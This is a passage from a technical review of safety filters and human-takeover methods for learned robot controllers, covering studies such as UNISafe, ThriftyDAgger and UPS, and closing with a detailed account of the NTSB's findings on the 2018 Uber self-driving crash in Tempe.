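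Safety trips of this kind are abrupt because they generally take control away when the system crosses a limit. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a safety filter based on barrier functions in a simulation of the X-62A flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. The network could hold altitude, heading and speed, but the filter had to supply the evasive manoeuvre when another aircraft was in the way.

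Singletary and colleagues then flight-tested their blending filter with a human pilot in place of the learned agent. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, the filter always enforced its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even though the pilot sometimes tried to break them on purpose. Such a pilot tests the filter harder than a well-behaved agent would. But 14 successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%, so the argument for safety has to rest mainly on the mathematics, with the flights as a check that the model matches the aircraft.

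Household robots have to recognise hazards in their camera images, a problem that these flights left out. A flight controller can simply compare a measured altitude with a limit. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that VISTA does not integrate real-world sensors or non-cooperative adversaries.

### Learning the hazard from images

Nobody can write down a margin function for spilling sweets in terms of joint angles. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learn every part of the filter from data:

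1. They record the robot handling the bag. Their 1,300 runs include 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which it lifts the bag safely and 150 in which it spills sweets.
2. They train a world model, a network that compresses each set of camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
3. They mark the images that show a failure and train a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state. Its output replaces $\ell$ in the reachability equation.
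4. They solve that equation approximately by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill any more sweets.

They call the result a latent safety filter. In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have made the task impossible. In one unsafe run, $V$ became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 runs, a block fell in 36% without the filter and 20% with it, and the filter raised safe successes from 64% to 80%.

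On a real arm, the researchers deliberately trained a bad policy. Its demonstrators lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced that to four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter seldom interferes with good behaviour.

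The filter also worked with differently coloured Skittles bags and a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

These filters switch abruptly between the policy and the fallback, which can disrupt the task. Turning $V$ into a barrier function would allow smooth intervention, but Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that current training methods don't produce a suitable $V$. One reason is that they train $V$ only on the fallback's actions, so its estimates are poor for the policy's actions, which a smooth filter has to evaluate.

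### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

World models can also wrongly predict safe outcomes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden zone. When the model had to predict what would happen there, it predicted that the car would jump back to a safe spot. A filter that relies on such a prediction allows the dangerous action.

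Their system, UNISafe, trains several small networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, leaving out the randomness that each network itself expects. This disagreement $u$ is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The filter then uses a new margin function for latent state $z$:

$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$, so reachability steers the robot away from known failures and from situations the model cannot predict.

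Conformal prediction sets $\epsilon$ from held-out runs. In the main real-world test, Seo and colleagues chose it so that, in at least 90% of new runs like the training runs, at least 90% of steps would stay below it. As with SAFE, this limits false alarms but does not bound how many dangers the filter misses.

That test used the game Jenga, in which the robot pulls a block from a tower without collapsing it. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that knock the tower down. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with the plain latent filter and in 8% with UNISafe. The towers all had the same arrangement, and the recorded actions stayed the same even when the filter moved the robot somewhere else, so the results are easier to interpret but less representative of real use.

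A simulated task, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, gives a fuller picture because live policies controlled the robot.

| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | none | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | plain latent | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Diffusion policy | none | 52% | 44% | 4% |
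| Diffusion policy | plain latent | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Diffusion policy | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

An assessor can't assume that adding a filter will do no harm, because a learned fallback can itself choose harmful actions. The plain filter made the diffusion policy worse. UNISafe cut that policy's failures by about two thirds but left more than a quarter of its runs unfinished.

Separating the kinds of uncertainty also helped. When Seo and colleagues also treated ordinary randomness as a danger, the reinforcement-learning policy failed in 18% of runs, slightly fewer than with UNISafe, but left 28% unfinished, compared with 8% with UNISafe.

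UNISafe halts the robot and requests human help if even the fallback's next step would lead to an unfamiliar situation. It did so in tests where the camera images differed greatly from the training images. A robot holding a full pan over a stove would need a separate argument that halting is safe.

### Predicting what the robot will learn about a person

In the stopping example, almost half of the distance came from not knowing what the person would do. A robot can often find out by watching, and *Deception Game* (2023) proposed a filter that takes this into account. Such a belief-space filter keeps probabilities for different kinds of behaviour and updates them as the person moves. Hu's version of the equation is

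$$V(z) = \min\Big\{g(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o \in \hat{U}(z)} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $g$ is the margin function, $u^e$ is the robot's action, $u^o$ is the other person's action, and $z$ combines the physical situation $x$ with the robot's current probabilities. The inner minimum selects the person's worst action from the set $\hat{U}(z)$, which excludes actions to which the robot assigns low probability. Because $F$ also predicts how the probabilities will change, the filter can account for what the robot is about to learn.

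In Hu's simulation, a car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. The pedestrian moves at up to 2 m/s along one axis, and the rider at up to 8 m/s. Once the probability that the person is a rider falls below 0.2, the car no longer has to allow for the higher speed.

Hu ran 1,000 trials against an opponent trained to cause accidents. The opponent learned to move ambiguously, so that the car couldn't tell which kind of person it was. Even so, the belief-space filter kept 94.3% of trials safe, and the car completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that considered only physical positions, 77.7% of trials were safe and the car completed its task in 37.6%. That filter prepares for every possible movement, so in theory it should be at least as safe. Its lower safety rate probably comes from errors in learning the filter, or from starting positions where no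 response could cover every movement.

The method depends on the car not ruling out the person's actual behaviour. Hu tested this in another 20,000 simulated runs, all starting from situations that the filter rated as safe. The car's inference was wrong in 475 runs, and 338 of those ended unsafely, compared with 100 of the other 19,525. Hu then trained a classifier to reject starting situations in which the inference would probably fail. This raised the safety rate that conformal prediction could certify from 97.34% to 99.21%. The classifier rejected about 5% of starts, and in those the car needs a more cautious filter or a human driver.

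The certificate covers encounters drawn from the same distribution as the simulated ones, with one fixed opponent. It also assumes that the filter's actions don't change how people behave, and Hu acknowledges that this may not hold when the filter and people strongly influence each other.

### Wrong models, excessive caution and unlisted harms

A filter can only be as good as its model of the robot and its surroundings. If the camera misses a person, a robot with a two-metre margin still drives into them. Designers can partly address this with wider bounds, tests on the real machine, and a separate distance sensor for the most serious hazards. UNISafe is designed to avoid situations that its model can't predict. But Seo and colleagues concede that a world model can also be wrong in familiar situations, and networks that make the same mistake won't disagree about it, as Ahmed and Begum found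 with their five policies. Neither Seo and colleagues nor Nakamura and colleagues claim a formal guarantee for the complete learned filter, so its assurance is only empirical, like TAIL-Safe's.

Excessive caution is a safety problem because an owner may switch off a filter that keeps interrupting the robot. Blending and belief-space filters both reduce this caution. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem during reinforcement learning. Its method trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the harm an action will lead to, and makes it pessimistic mainly where it is uncertain and the predicted harm is above average. In a simulated button-pressing task, this cut the harm score from 9.5 without a critic to 6.0, with about the same reward. An older critic that is pessimistic everywhere had a harm score of 5.6 but led to less reward. The results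 varied enough between runs that the two critics' harm scores are hard to tell apart.

Harms that nobody specified are the hardest for a filter to prevent. A filter that only prevents collisions will let a robot put the metal bowl in the microwave, and Nakamura and colleagues have to recompute $V$ whenever they add a constraint. *AnySafe* (2025) removes part of that work. While the robot is running, its filter can take an image of a situation to avoid and treat latent states that are similar enough to the image as failures. An owner could in principle show it a picture of a spill.

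Someone still has to anticipate the harm. UNISafe can sometimes detect an accident nobody listed, because the accident may look unlike anything in the training data. It would probably miss the metal bowl, because a bowl going into a microwave looks much the same whatever it is made of.

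## Robots that learn from human takeovers

When a robot halts and asks for help, as it does with UNISafe, the person who takes over also shows what to do in a situation that the training data lacked. In interactive imitation learning, people correct a robot while it runs, and the corrections become training data. The safety case for such a robot has to cover both the takeovers and a policy that changes with every round of training.

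### DAgger: corrections without control

DAgger (dataset aggregation), the algorithm that VIPER adapted to train its decision trees, is designed to limit compounding errors. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations its demonstrators encountered can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ errors on average over $T$ steps. For example, if the error rate is one in a thousand and a run lasts 500 steps, a robot that recovers immediately from every mistake makes half an error per run on average, while one that does everything wrong after its first mistake makes about 107.

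DAgger works in much the same rounds as VIPER, except that the expert who gives the right action for each situation can be a person instead of a neural network. The expert can also control the robot part of the time while the software collects these situations. In that case, the robot executes either the expert's action or the policy's at each step, chosen at random regardless of whether the robot is in danger. The probability of choosing the policy's action increases from round to round.

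Given enough rounds and data, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies, up to a constant,

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a run, $\pi$ is the learned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. The error rate $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest any single policy could have achieved on the situations from all rounds. The factor $u$ is the most one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee may be no better than for plain imitation.

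### HG-DAgger: the person decides

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, where a half-trained policy can crash without hurting anyone. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) wanted to train a real car, and *HG-DAgger* describes another problem with using people as experts. Under DAgger, the car sometimes responds to the person's steering and sometimes follows the policy instead, which feels to the person like a lag. People change how they steer to compensate, and the policy learns from the distorted steering.

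In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the policy drive the car and takes over when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe situation. They keep full control until they hand it back. Only their actions during takeovers go into the training data, so the new examples mostly show how to recover.

The software also records a measure of doubt at each takeover. The policy consists of several neural networks, and doubt is the spread of their outputs. Kelly and colleagues averaged the last quarter of these records, which come from the best-trained policies, and used the result as a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre, and 20 times as many road departures, when a run began above the threshold as when it began below it. They used the threshold only to assess the policy, and deferred using it to trigger a switch to a more cautious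 controller.

In the road test, a real car weaved between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six departures. Judging by the reported rates, the DAgger and plain imitation policies drove only about a kilometre each, and Kelly and colleagues say the data are too limited to support strong statistical conclusions. A safety driver and an expert with a second steering wheel supervised the car.

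Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it. The threshold also depends on the person's timing. If a driver habitually takes over late, when doubt has already risen, the threshold will probably be too high.

### EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger: the robot decides

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, propose a robot-gated method that bases the decision on the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. *CubeDAgger* (2025) states the rule in full. The policy may act only if

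$$|a - a^{\pi}| \le \bar\Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^{\pi} \le \bar\sigma$$

where $a$ is the expert's action, $a^{\pi}$ is the ensemble's average action and $\sigma^{\pi}$ is the spread within the ensemble. The first condition requires an action from the expert at every step, so the person has to keep steering even while the robot acts on its own. Only the second could call back someone who is busy with other work. Kelly and colleagues add that EnsembleDAgger provides no way to choose the threshold for the spread.

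Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that neither condition measures danger well. A large difference from the person's action is harmless while the gripper moves through open space, but a small one can ruin a grasp. A familiar situation can also leave little room for error, as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth. ThriftyDAgger therefore triggers a takeover if either the ensemble's spread or the estimated risk of failure is high. It estimates this risk as $1 - Q$, where $Q$ is a trained network's prediction of the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal from the current situation.

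The supervisor sets a budget, such as takeover requests in 1% of steps. The software sets each of the two thresholds so that 1% of the situations the robot has visited so far exceed it. The robot must meet a stricter standard to regain control, with its risk below the median and its proposed action close to what the person is doing. The stricter standard makes takeovers longer but less frequent.

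In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier robot-gated methods, in which the robot decides when to hand over control based on how much it predicts its action would differ from the person's. The table lists takeovers and human actions as averages per successful training run.

| Method | Trigger for a takeover | Takeovers | Human actions | Success alone | Success with help |
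|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | none | none | none | 24 of 100 | not tested |
| SafeDAgger | predicted difference | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| LazyDAgger | predicted difference, stricter return | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | the person's judgement | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | spread or risk | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
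| ThriftyDAgger without risk | spread | 0.99 | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without spread | risk | 0.79 | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were at least as informative as the takeovers a person chose. The table only partly supports this, because ThriftyDAgger's policy also had more human actions to learn from. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, and people controlled about 42% of the steps in ThriftyDAgger's successful runs, compared with 17% in HG-DAgger's. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar numbers of human actions. ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference too small to show which is better.

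The budget also allows more takeovers than it seems to, because each trigger has its own 1% threshold. In the ring task, the spread triggered takeovers in 1.15% of steps and the risk in 0.79%, or nearly 2% together.

A more serious problem for a safety case is that the threshold is set according to how much help is available. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are on duty. The robot would then carry on in situations it would have handed over during the day. A maker concerned with safety would have to fix the acceptable risk first and then work out how many operators that requires.

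### Asking a question before requesting a takeover

All these methods offer the robot only one kind of help. If someone tells it to put a cup "in a bin" and there are two bins, a takeover is an expensive way to find out which one they mean. KnowNo can ask, but it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, combines the two kinds of help in a system called uncertainty-aware policy steering, or UPS:

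1. A diffusion policy proposes ten different movement sequences. A world model predicts the camera images that each would lead to.
2. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". The software merges descriptions that mean the same and adds the option "none of the above".
3. A second vision-language model, the verifier, gives each option a probability of matching the instruction.
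4. Conformal prediction decides which options to keep. If one movement is left, the robot executes it. If several options are left, it asks the person a question and runs the check again with the clarified instruction. If only "none of the above" is left, it requests a takeover.

The paper illustrates the three outcomes with a block and several holes. When the instruction names the back left hole, the verifier gives a score of 0.83 to the movement that ends there. When the person asks for the hole on their dominant-hand side, the left and right holes get 0.42 and 0.39, so the robot asks which one they mean. When the person wants the front left hole, which none of the proposed movements reaches, "none of the above" gets 0.87.

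If all ten movements end in the right hole, a verifier asked directly tends to choose it and overlook the possibility that the person is left-handed. UPS therefore has the verifier list possible intentions $\theta$ behind the instruction $L$ first, and then computes the probability of each option $y$ as

$$P(y) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid L)$$

Suppose it puts the chance that the person is left-handed at 30%. Then "none of the above" gets a probability of about 0.3, because no proposed movement would suit a left-handed person. If the threshold is low enough, both options stay in the set and the robot asks.

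UPS's calibration is also stricter than KnowNo's. KnowNo's set only has to contain one acceptable option, which is how its robot could put the Coke in the top drawer without asking. UPS scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the verifier gave any correct option at any stage, so the set should contain every correct option. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 instructions per task, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. The guarantee holds for that mixture, and a household that gives mostly vague instructions could see a different rate. The guarantee also assumes that the world model's predictions and the descriptions are correct.

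UPS uses the human corrections to train a small second network and leaves the original policy unchanged. During a takeover, the policy keeps computing the action it would have taken, and the second network learns the difference between that action and the person's. In later runs, UPS applies these learned corrections to only half of the ten proposals, so that the robot keeps the abilities it already had. The verifier then needs recalibrating because the proposals have changed. A manufacturer that retrains its robots every week would have to recalibrate the verifier each time for the guarantee to hold.

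### How UPS compares

Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with HG-DAgger and a version of EnsembleDAgger in which disagreement within the ensemble triggers the takeover. A real arm placed a cup in one of two bins and inserted a block into one of two holes. A simulated arm placed a nut on a peg. The intervention rate is the share of steps in a run that had human input, averaged over 40 trials. Success rates are also based on 40 trials. For UPS, the success rate before retraining includes the benefit of choosing among proposals and asking questions.

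| Task | Method | Intervention rate | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | UPS | 0.06 | 75% | 85% |
| Cup | HG-DAgger | 0.10 | 35% | 52.5% |
| Cup | EnsembleDAgger | 0.16 | 35% | 45% |
| Block | UPS | 0.05 | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Block | HG-DAgger | 0.06 | 30% | 35% |
| Block | EnsembleDAgger | 0.26 | 30% | 32.5% |
| Simulated nut | UPS | 0.058 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
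| Simulated nut | HG-DAgger | 0.20 | 35% | 52.5% |
| Simulated nut | EnsembleDAgger | 0.27 | 35% | 37.5% |

UPS has the lowest intervention rate and the highest success rate on every task, but it already had most of its lead in success rate before any retraining. Learning from corrections added ten percentage points on each task, or four more successes in 40 trials, a gain that could be due to chance on any single task. HG-DAgger gained more on two of the three tasks, though it started from a lower success rate. The results therefore support sampling several movements and asking questions more strongly than they support UPS's way of collecting corrections.

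The tests were also narrow. For the two real tasks, Yuan and colleagues drew the test instructions from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the results don't show how well the verifier handles new wording. The cup test included 20 clear instructions, but only five cases where the policy could not place the cup as told and one where it failed to grasp it. That is very little evidence on how reliably UPS requests a takeover when it needs one.

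### Measuring the supervisor's effort

The intervention rate counts a question as a single step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering. This favours UPS, the only one of the three methods that asks questions. If UPS asked one question in each of the 20 trials with an ambiguous instruction, its advantage over HG-DAgger in the cup task would disappear once reading and answering a question took about 8% of a run, or 2.4 seconds of a 30-second run. The threshold would be 2% in the block task and about 28% in simulation.

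The same measure also understates the effort HG-DAgger requires, because its supervisor must watch every run in full but the rate counts only the steps in which they act. If watching counted as effort, HG-DAgger's rate would be 1 on every task. A fair comparison would report the time spent steering, answering and watching separately.

Hoque and colleagues include the cost of switching between tasks. They define the supervisor's burden as

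$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per run, $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, and $I$ is the number of human actions per takeover. With the figures from the ring task, the burden is $1.49L + 20.3$ for HG-DAgger and $0.88L + 43.6$ for ThriftyDAgger. ThriftyDAgger is cheaper only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps, roughly a third of a run. That could be realistic for someone who has to put down other work and make sense of an unfamiliar scene, but hardly for someone who is already watching.

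In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated arms doing the ring task. They played a memory card game between requests when using the robot-gated methods, but only watched the robots when using HG-DAgger.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found | Steps each robot spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | no card game | not reported |
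| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 |

The robots placed almost twice as many rings with ThriftyDAgger as with HG-DAgger, even though the HG-DAgger supervisors had no other task. Hoque and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to monitor several robots at once. This is a good argument for robot-gated control of fleets, provided that the robots can detect when they need help.

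However, the study does not suggest that one person could run a large fleet of such robots. Each session lasted 350 steps, and with ThriftyDAgger the person was steering for about half of them. Each robot needed about 60 steps of human control, so one person could serve at most five robots, even if no requests overlapped and switching took no time. Even with only three robots, some requests overlapped, and the robots waited about ten steps per takeover on average. The study counts waiting as lost work. An arm holding a ring can wait safely, but a robot carrying a hot pan past a child may not be able to, so a safety case would need the longest wait as well as the average.

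Failures in which the robot doesn't request a takeover matter most for safety, because the supervisor gets no warning of them. A higher success rate after retraining doesn't always mean fewer of these unannounced failures. Before retraining, UPS completed 30 of its 40 cup trials, rightly requested a takeover in six, asked for unnecessary help in one, and executed a movement that failed in three. After retraining, it completed 34 and failed without requesting a takeover in the other six, twice as many unannounced failures as before. In simulation, these failures fell from six to four. All of these numbers are too small to show a trend.

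A fall in the takeover rate may mean that the policy has improved, but it can also have other causes. With a robot-gated method, the policy's estimate of its own uncertainty may have become worse. With a human-gated method, the supervisor may have stopped paying attention, as the safety driver did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. To tell these cases apart, a maker could have someone review recordings of runs without takeovers and count the moments when a person should have stepped in.

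## The supervisor in the car: the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. As in HG-DAgger, the operator had to watch throughout and decide when to step in.

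The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign legal fault. Its investigators used the car's data and video of the road and the operator.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal it assigned based on the object's type. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

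| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | The car is doing 44 mph. The operator has just looked down. |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | The car comes out of a bend, 243 feet from the point of impact. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | stationary, or along the left lane | |
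| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around the object. |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | The software registers an emergency and holds off braking. The operator looks up about 0.2 seconds later. |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | An alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown. |
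| 0.02 | | | The operator turns the wheel. The car is doing 39 mph. |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could not work out speed or direction from a single position, so it usually treated the object as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel along the left lane. Herzberg was walking across the road, which her successive positions would have shown if the software had kept them. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only after tracking them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

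The repeated changes were a sign that the software didn't know what it was tracking, but nothing in the design turned this doubt into caution. Slowing down early would have taken little effort. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 20.0 m/s and was 74.1 m from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of

$$\frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{20.0^2}{2 \times 74.1} \approx 2.7 \text{ m/s}^2,$$

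which is moderate braking. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have taken 8 to 9 m/s².

### The delay before emergency braking

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds, to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second. Meanwhile, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the second began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

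Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay made the car slower to respond to all emergencies, and Uber relied on the operator to deal with the real ones. Failure detectors face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed failures.

The delay probably mattered less than the seconds before it. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the braking force could build up only slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on the rate of build-up to 20 m/s³. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 25 mph.

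### The car's own braking system

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and bicyclists. This was what work on learned controllers calls a safety filter, and it was separate from the system under test. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. According to Volvo and Uber, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

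Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors and were run by the system's manufacturer. In the actual crash, the car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was supposed to detect pedestrians. However, a British research centre, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. At the speed of the crash, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

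The NTSB found that switching off this system without fully replacing its abilities had removed a layer of protection. It accepted that a system in development would make errors, but was concerned that Uber had removed other protections and left the operator to make up for them.

### What the operator saw

The camera facing the operator showed that she spent almost 11 minutes, or 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

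The operator told investigators she had been using the tablet for recording events, but its data showed no input from her near the time of the crash. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show to her phone for the whole trip.

Police returned to the site four nights later with an officer dressed like Herzberg and holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the same car at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet away. This shows that there was enough light, but not how soon a driver at 44 mph would have noticed someone they weren't expecting.

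The NTSB therefore made a separate estimate for an attentive driver. Such a driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was in the bend, but she would have been in the driver's normal field of view once the road straightened, leaving two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

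### Why attention fails

Two effects make supervision of this kind unreliable. In vigilance decline, people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. In automation complacency, they monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. The NTSB cites studies that found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes. Complacency is weaker when the task is simple and stronger when the machine seldom fails, so improving the automation can make its supervisor worse at catching the remaining failures.

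Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and this operator had completed it 73 times with the system driving. If the fatal situation occurred once in 50,000 trips, she had about a 0.15% chance of encountering it in 73 trips. Operators did encounter other people crossing outside crosswalks, so they had some reason to stay alert, but nearly all the time they spent watching the road must have been uneventful.

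In Hoque and colleagues' test with three simulated arms, the robots also placed fewer rings when a person had to watch for problems than when the robots asked for help. But the sessions were short and each person had several robots to watch, so the result is better evidence about divided attention than about vigilance over a long shift.

Even a supervisor who looks up in time needs a moment to understand the scene, decide what to do and move. In Tempe, the operator looked up about a second before impact. She began to steer almost a second later and braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up, 0.7 seconds after the impact. One case cannot establish a typical takeover time, but it shows how little the one-second delay could achieve. Without an alert at the start of the delay, it could help only an operator who had already seen the danger.

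The supervisor deliberately broke Uber's rules by using her phone, so neither effect fully explains or excuses what she did. The NTSB still described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also linked her distraction to complacency, noting that she had completed this trip successfully 73 times.

### Staffing and monitoring

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said a new tablet had made recording events simpler and the change let it run more cars. The operator now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague who might notice a hazard or object to the operator using a phone.

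Uber's rules required operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake. Operators could go up to 4.5 hours without a break. Uber also banned phones. *I'm the Operator*, a 2022 WIRED feature reprinted by True Story Award, describes a poster in the company's garage that showed a driver staring at a phone, with the warning "It Can Wait".

Uber could check whether operators followed these rules, because every car had a camera facing the driver. But supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its policy called for dismissal. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

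The 18 instances matter more for a safety case than one operator's conduct, because a company that relies on its operators' attention needs evidence that they are attentive. Uber already had evidence from its own recordings that some were not.

### The Board's findings

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against their complacency. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no manager responsible only for safety.

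Two further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona required no application or safety plan for tests with a person in the car.

The Board made six recommendations:

- It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing such systems on public roads.
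- It asked NHTSA to evaluate these assessments, including how companies monitor their operators' attention.
- It asked Arizona to require an application that covers the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.
- It asked Arizona to have experts review each application before it grants a permit.
- It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.
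- It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

Self-assessments were voluntary at the time. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

### Who was to blame

Prosecutors considered charges against both Uber and the operator. The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. There, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also said police should investigate the operator further, according to Fortune (2019). Fortune also reports that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

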